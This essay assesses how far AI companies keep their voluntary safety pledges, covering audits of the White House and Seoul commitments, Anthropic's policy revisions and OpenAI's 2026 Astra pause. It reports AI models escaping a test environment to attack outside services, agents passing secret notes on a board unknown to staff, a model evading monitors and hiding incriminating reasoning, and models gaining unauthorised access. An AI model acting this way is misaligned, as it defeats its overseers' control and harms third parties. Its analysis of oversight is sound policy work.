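Most audits of AI companies' safety pledges rely on what the companies choose to publish. Nobody has a complete record of what the companies do about safety, whereas the organisers of the climate game knew exactly how many chips each player had given.

### What the companies promised

Each company that joined the White House pledge of 2023 accepted the same eight commitments:

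1. Have staff and outsiders attack its models to look for dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking. The industry calls this red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying them.
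5. Help people tell whether AI made a recording or an image.
6. Publish what its models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies that signed in July 2023 made these promises only for models more powerful than any then on the market, while those that signed in September made them only for models more powerful than their own best model. Both groups intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

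In the Seoul text of May 2024, which AGORA reproduces, companies affirmed nearly the same list of practices and also promised three outcomes: to manage the risks of their models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open about it with outsiders. Managing the risks means assessing a model before release, setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explaining how the company will stay below them. Companies promised not to develop or release a model at all if they cannot stay below the thresholds. Accountability means assigning roles and providing enough resources for this work. The third outcome allows companies to withhold details if sharing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

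The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company can therefore weaken its safety framework without necessarily breaking the Seoul promise.

### Thirty questions about the White House pledge

The fullest audit of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2025). It scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports, showed that it did what the phrase described.

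One question is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. They built trust and safety assessments into their launch process and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI scored zero because the auditors found no document from it that met their test. It clearly employs people to do this work, since it regularly reports on malicious users it has stopped.

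Scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. About half of the final answers are "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The full team discussed the other 117 answers until it agreed. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments are often worded too vaguely to tell what would fulfil them.

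OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The reported average is 52, 53 or 54 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, and the company scores it lists average 52.5 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, though some of the 11 mostly used other companies' models and had few weights to protect. The highest average was 92 per cent, for helping people recognise AI-made recordings and images. That figure was inflated because eight of the 14 companies with full marks made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

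The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent. The eight that signed in September averaged 43 per cent by the scores in the paper's list, although the figure in its text is 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the July companies' existing business better. That would be a selection effect, and the individual scores support it. Six of the July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, which was below the September average.

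### Who published a framework after Seoul

Twenty companies have made the Seoul promise: the original 16, then 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks their safety frameworks. It also came up with the idea for them, so it has some stake in their success. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

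METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI rules but had not written a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The six companies without a framework still had none in the spring of 2026, and Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none that June. Nobody seems to have recounted all 20 companies since, so the latest full count of those with frameworks is still 12.

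This is a poor result for a promise that was easy to keep and to check. Mistral, a French company, missed the deadline, which was a summit in Paris.

The companies also promised to do more than publish a framework. METR lists which frameworks contain which elements, and combining its lists shows how many companies published the most important elements.

| By December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had made the Seoul promise | 20 |
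| Had published a framework for severe risks | 12 |
| Had also set capability thresholds | 9 |
| Had also set conditions for halting a release | 8 |
| Had also set conditions for halting development | 6 |

The six in the last row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The count requires thresholds based on capability, although the Seoul text lets companies define them in other ways. It also includes xAI, even though its framework describes thresholds that the company "may utilize".

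The publication dates are the best evidence that the pledge had some effect. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the summit and the pledge's deadline, and xAI published a draft. They might all have done so eventually, but so many are unlikely to have chosen that month by coincidence, so the pledge probably affected at least the timing. Future frameworks will be weaker evidence of its effect because some laws now require them.

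### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Each framework gets a score between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with 10 for a bare mention and 50 for a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

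The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33) scored highest, and Cohere (8) scored lowest. The standard is deliberately demanding, and aviation had decades to develop its methods. But some of the gaps have little to do with immature science. Seven of the 12 companies said nothing about internal audits of their risk management, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

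Stelling and colleagues also asked how well a company would do if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion:

$$\text{peer ceiling} = \sum_{j=1}^{65} w_j \max_i s_{ij}$$

Here s_ij is company i's mark on criterion j, and w_j is that criterion's weight. If one company scored 90 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10 and 90, each would average 50, but a company that matched the higher mark on each would average 90. For the real frameworks, the paper's abstract puts this ceiling at 51 per cent. The results in the 2026 revision put it at 54, because the ceiling for risk analysis is 39 per cent there instead of 28. Both overall ceilings are about three times the median.

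Improvement may be harder than that suggests. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier. G42, for example, scored 90 per cent for promising yearly external audits. A company whose models never come near a dangerous threshold gives up nothing by promising to stop there, while Anthropic or OpenAI might have to keep that promise. SaferAI, the non-profit responsible for the grades, also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third.

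Grades for documents can differ a lot from grades for conduct. Meta scored 21 per cent in this audit of documents and Google DeepMind 20, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5. xAI's case is more worrying. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing the model, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, left out the draft's specific thresholds.

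Grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, starting with 3.0 in February 2026.

### Are companies getting better?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a scorecard that tracks companies over time. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside reviewers then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

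Anthropic again came first, with the same C+ as in the previous edition. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small changes between editions mean little, because the institute added indicators on military work and serious incidents, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked.

The main negative finding was that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model approached a dangerous threshold. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

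The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its worries. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for anyone to use.

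These are good reasons to treat the letter grades with caution, but they matter less for the finding about weakened promises, because anyone can compare an old framework with a new one. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of two companies and found the same tendency. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace, and later changed this to a "substantial" acceleration over historical rates. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies, and later wrote that it "may" do so. Neither company gave a clear justification, whereas Anthropic explained its changes at length, as the Seoul text requires.

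### Did companies keep the cheap promises?

If companies care mainly about appearances, they should keep easy promises more often than burdensome ones, as members of the Global Compact did. The White House audit offers a rough test of this. In the table, the number of companies comes from Wang and colleagues, while the burden of each promise is only an estimate.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, of 16 | Likely cost |
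|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | Very low, since it doubles as advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Very low |
| Say what models should not be used for | 15 | Low |
| Share information with other companies | 9 | Moderate |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Moderate |
| Test for every danger named in the pledge | 2 | High |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | High |
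| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Low |

Most of the table fits the prediction. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models.

Cost does not explain the last row, since a large company could easily pay for some public education. Nor does it explain why eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems. Such rewards cost little by the standards of these companies and work only if people hear about them. Perhaps neither promise mattered much to anyone inside the companies. Cost seems to explain a good deal, but a company can also neglect an inexpensive promise when nobody asks about it.

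Cost is also hard to separate from secrecy. A company advertises what its models can do, but it has a legitimate reason to hide how it catches spies among its staff. Suppose that a share p of companies carry out a practice, and that a share d of those publish evidence of it. The auditor sees only

$$\text{score} = p \times d$$

A score of 17 per cent for protecting model weights could mean that every company protects them but only one in six publishes evidence of it, which would be a mild failure of openness. It could also mean that only one in six protects them and all of those publish evidence, which would be alarming.

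The use of models inside companies raises a similar problem. In the 2026 index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it reported that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. We would expect this from the reputation mechanism, since the public cannot see these models. But the other companies may have done the same or worse, and marking OpenAI down for answering gives them a reason to stay silent.

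### Looking inside the companies

An auditor with access to internal documents can get closer to p. Anthropic has given METR such access several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its models very low but not negligible. METR (2026) did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that companies use internally, with Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part alongside Anthropic.

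An auditor with such access can also tell the public whether the withheld material matters, an assurance that readers of a company's own publications lack. METR stated that the information the companies redacted was not important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

An auditor who has only a company's publications could overestimate or underestimate what the company does. But internal access requires the company's consent, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to grant it to METR.

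Even perfect access would show only compliance, not effectiveness, and the White House audit scored no companies that had stayed out of the pledge.

The 2026 index includes two companies that had not signed the Seoul pledge, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. They averaged 0.67 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, while the seven signatories averaged 1.45. This comparison does not show that the pledge caused the difference. Signing is itself one of the 37 indicators, so it can raise a company's grade even if nothing else changes. Both non-signatories are also Chinese and answer to different regulators. Alibaba Cloud scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which had both signed.

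Researchers could still audit the White House pledge better by applying the same 30 questions to each company's publications from before July 2023, and to the publications of developers that never signed, such as Mistral. If signatories improved more than the others after signing, and mostly on the subjects they had made promises about, the pledge would deserve some credit. The comparison would miss anything companies did but did not publish.

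## What AI companies did when a commitment became costly

Most of the promises that auditors have checked required companies to give up little, so a high score is weak evidence of what a company will do when a promise threatens a profitable model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both faced that situation since 2025, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Much of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from the companies' own announcements.

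### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model reached a capability threshold, or Anthropic could not yet show that the model was well below one, the company had to apply the next level of safeguards.

That rule took effect in May 2025. Anthropic could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give serious help to people making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it launched the model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It used programs called classifiers to monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers. Because weights are very large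 files, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and the company would have a better chance of noticing.

The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic has since called the overall cost of ASL-3 reasonable, so the case shows that the company would keep its promise when the burden was moderate.

Anthropic had also just made the promise easier to keep. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model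 added little to it. That may be right, but the timing is awkward. In March the company had also dropped a commitment to define its tests for each safety level before it built models that needed the level below. The launch drew complaints such as *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Anthropic (2026) believes the policy caused the safeguards, and writes that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. Some other companies then introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, which would count in the policy's favour, or they may have been responding to the same danger, in which case Anthropic might have built its classifiers without a policy too.

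### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had not yet had to pause work on any model to keep the commitment.

In its announcement, Anthropic credited the policy with the ASL-3 safeguards. It also claimed some credit for the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within a few months of its own, and for laws that now require such documents.

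Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. This mostly did not happen, because the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, governments had prioritized competitiveness and economic growth.

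The safeguards for more capable models also looked much harder to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it had such protection might have had to pause for a very long time.

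Anthropic's main argument was that a careful company should not pause alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose that the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 per cent from a careful company's models and 3 per cent from its rivals', and that the two can be added. A pause by the careful company would reduce the total from 4 to 3.5 per cent if its rivals' risk rose to 3.5 per cent, but would increase the total if their risk rose to 4.5 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but Anthropic would lose business by pausing in either case, so it has a reason to favour the second assumption.

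Anthropic had another reason for the change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy gave the company an incentive to find that its models were not dangerous, since the opposite finding could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Pause commitments have this weakness when companies test their own models. Using outside testers could reduce the problem while keeping the commitment.

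Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It also promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its other commitments did not cover, which left it free to decide against a pause.

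### Did Anthropic break its word?

From the start, Anthropic reserved the right to revise its policy, and the policy contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it to let the company lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

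Anthropic staff had described the policy in stronger terms. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

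Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he considers unworkable, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz similarly prefers an open reversal to a quiet breach later, but believes the reversal will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

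Hubinger maintained that he had said only where the lines were, not that they would never move. That defence would be stronger if Anthropic had corrected people who thought the lines were fixed. Like the players who made promises in the experiments, Anthropic's staff had raised other people's expectations, and the company benefited from the goodwill. Anthropic seems to have broken a promise as many listeners reasonably understood it, even though the written policy allowed the change.

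Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that under the commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted much more criticism, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, partly because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

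Williams and Freund qualify their approval because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and must submit a report to outside reviewers only under narrow conditions. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

### Clauses that tie safeguards to competitors

Other AI companies had escape clauses similar to Anthropic's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks judged the risk of their models partly by comparison with rivals' models. A company with such a clause can weaken its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

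OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as introducing "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line stating that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

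Under OpenAI's conditions, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it. These limits are sensible, but a company that stays only slightly more careful than its least careful rival still lets that rival roughly determine how careful it is.

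Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that two equally dangerous models could both fall below the threshold, because an attacker denied one could use the other. Google DeepMind said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available.

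These clauses have some logic, since refusing to help terrorists may protect nobody if they can already get the same help from another company's model. But before a company can use that argument, it has to know what the rival's model can do, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own would add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge these things reliably, since Anthropic could not even settle whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold. Attackers may also not know which model is the most dangerous, or may use two models together.

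The argument is weaker still for harms that come from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, because each additional careless company exposes more users. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Small steps can also add up. If seven companies in turn each accept 10 per cent more risk than the last, the final level is

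$$1.1^7 \approx 1.95$$

times the original. Risk has almost doubled, although every company could truthfully describe its own step as small.

Anthropic kept a competitor clause in version 3.0 but reversed its starting point.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy from October 2024 | Version 3.0, for "highly capable" models |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Keep strong safeguards, pausing if necessary | Delay until it matches them |
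| One has a dangerous model and weak safeguards | May lower its own | No duty to delay |
| It cannot tell | Keep strong safeguards, pausing if necessary | No duty to delay |

The big difference is in the last row, which may well be the usual situation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or will soon have one. Suppose there are four such competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic has a 70 per cent chance of getting good evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have good evidence about all four only 24 per cent of the time. Better outside audits would therefore make this commitment more demanding without any change to its wording.

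Anthropic also promised to delay if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon match a "highly capable" model, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. The bar for "highly capable" is very high, because a model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

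In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another secret notes for months on a message board that its staff did not know about.

OpenAI was also developing a more capable model, Astra, which had no part in the attack. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards,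 but Forlini describes the requirement as a pause. The 2025 version of the framework has a section on "increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", which fits either description.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more details on 18 August, and the company provided the rest in September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Likely main cause |
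|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the attack | Stopped its frontier models running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack |
| Undated, for two weeks | Paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release | The attack |
| 7 August | Began monitoring all use of Astra with tools | The framework |
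| By 18 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | New safeguards in place |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards it judged sufficient |

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring required extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost time may have hurt the company more than the expense. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. However, only 27 days passed between the warning of 7 August and the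 release.

Some of the new safeguards appear to be substantial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

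OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try, and was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model anyway. The framework left that judgement to OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the release.

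OpenAI was also slow to explain the attack. On 18 August, weeks afterwards, it had still not published a full technical account but promised one "in the coming weeks". Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the new safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had not set a deadline for the account, so it did not miss one. xAI more clearly broke a promise when it released Grok 4 without the usual safety document.

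### How much of the pause was due to the framework?

The attack probably caused most of the two-week pause. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. Earlier in the week of the 7 August announcement, an employee said at a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI has not said when the pause began, but if it began in July, the August finding about Astra cannot have been the original reason.

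OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening. These statements do not settle the matter, because a company might well prefer to be seen as following a plan than as responding to an embarrassment.

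OpenAI also had a strong self-interested reason to act. A model that breaks out of a test can damage its developer's computers and expose the company to claims from its victims. Under Responsible Care, accident prevention seems to have worked, but pollution cuts did not. Pausing to repair an insecure test environment is more like accident prevention, so OpenAI might have paused for a while even if it had never written a framework.

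Legal risk gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that weakens its protections after recognising a danger in writing will struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. If fear of lawsuits affected OpenAI's decision, the framework may have contributed indirectly by putting the danger in writing.

At the same time, the Trump administration was working on a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, and it briefed selected companies that same week. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay Astra. A company that expects officials to examine its next model has good reason to look careful, whether or not it has a framework.

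Concern about losing staff may also have contributed to the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. That is an outsider's guess, and those who left may have had other reasons, but losing researchers would quickly hurt a frontier company.

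OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors could have pressed them either to release a model on schedule or to delay it. A delay would mean less revenue to show buyers, but a second attack just before the sale might deter them.

The measures of 7 August are the easiest to attribute to the framework. Astra had not attacked anyone, and OpenAI could have kept the finding private or waited for firmer evidence. Instead it acted on a threshold written before the model existed and announced the finding. It then applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra, and a significant number of tasks remained on hold until they met those rules. The framework probably also lengthened the delay to the largest run, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

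A comparison with Anthropic gives some support to this reading. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, but Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, and four days before OpenAI's statement of 18 August it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's framework still called for slowing down, and OpenAI did so. The incidents differed, however, because OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, while Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake. OpenAI also had Astra to worry about, and two companies are far too few to rule out other explanations.

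OpenAI slowed down while its main rival carried on, and then released what it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. This is evidence against the view that competition always prevents a company from slowing down alone. The Future of Life Institute's July index had listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their pause pledges, so even a weakened pledge may have some effect. But the pause was short and partial, and research and product work continued. It is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model for a year, which is closer to what Anthropic feared its old policy might require.

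OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models are reaching the framework's thresholds. The company may have learned enough to write a better one, but it could also move the thresholds so that they no longer constrain it. Outsiders will be able to check for this by comparing the two versions.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it would not bear the burden alone, but in 2026 it accepted a heavy penalty in a dispute with the US military. It had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

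According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September, and the company asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

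The customer that punished Anthropic objected to the company's limits, much as American politicians had objected to the banks' climate alliance. The largest American banks left that alliance, but Anthropic went to court.

Anthropic's managers may have thought the uses wrong, or feared that staff would resign if they gave in. They may also have expected other customers to trust a company that stood up to the government. The refusal is hard to explain by Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally, because a less careful rival could sell the Pentagon an unrestricted model. Perhaps the company cares about what its own models do as well as about the total risk, as a doctor might refuse to take part in an execution even though another doctor will attend.

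The limits were also easier to uphold than the pause commitment. Anthropic could easily tell whether the Pentagon had rejected its terms, but it struggled to tell whether a model had passed a threshold for biological weapons. It could also refuse one customer and still train models and sell them to everyone else. Mowshowitz, who criticised the company over the pause commitment, gave it credit for its conduct in this dispute, and wrote that he has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will take a stand later.

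## How far the earlier record applies to AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI are only two companies, and most of their hard decisions date from 2026. A forecast about AI pledges therefore has to rely on the older cases, which differ from AI in several ways. The last column of the table covers the White House pledge of 2023, the Seoul promise and the pact that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

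| | Rio Declaration | Earth Charter | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | More than 170 governments | Thousands of organisations of every kind | Members of one trade association | 6 to 20 companies each |
| Precision | Low | Very low | High on procedures, low on results | Mostly low, with a few dates |
| Reporting | Voluntary national reports | None | Yearly self-assessment | Companies' own publications, a few outside reviews |
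| Visibility of a breach | Hard to prove | Hard even to define | Emissions public, most else hidden | Missing documents visible, skipped tests hidden |
| Cost of compliance | Largely up to each government | Almost nothing | Moderate | Low for documents, possibly huge for delays |
| Rivalry | Some, over trade and growth | None | Moderate | Intense |
| Path into law | Treaties and court rulings, over decades | A few borrowed phrases | Little | State and EU law within about two years |

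In most rows of the table, AI companies resemble chemical manufacturers more than governments, though the last row is a big exception. The resemblance is discouraging because Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, didn't cut pollution.

### A small group of fierce competitors

A reporter can ask six companies in one afternoon whether they have hired an auditor, which nobody could do with the Earth Charter's endorsers. Small numbers also make it easier for the companies to trust one another. Suppose a developer will hold back a dangerous model only if every other signatory does the same, and it thinks each of them is 90 per cent likely to, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them hold back is

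$$0.9^{5} \approx 0.59 \quad \text{with five others,} \qquad 0.9^{19} \approx 0.14 \quad \text{with nineteen}$$

Nineteen is the number of partners each company has under the Seoul promise, and five is the number under the new pact.

But the new group is small partly because some competitors did not join. All six signatories are American. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer, so a signatory that slows down still has to worry about them. A small group can also agree to relax its rules, as the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did when members threatened to leave.

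Competition makes AI developers' promises harder to keep, but it can also help enforce them. A rival's engineers have the skill to test a newly released model and a commercial motive to publish what they find. Business customers can often switch models in days, so a developer that breaks their trust could lose sales if those customers care about safety. On balance, competition probably does more harm than good, because rivals can test only released models, and the promises that are hardest to keep concern unreleased ones.

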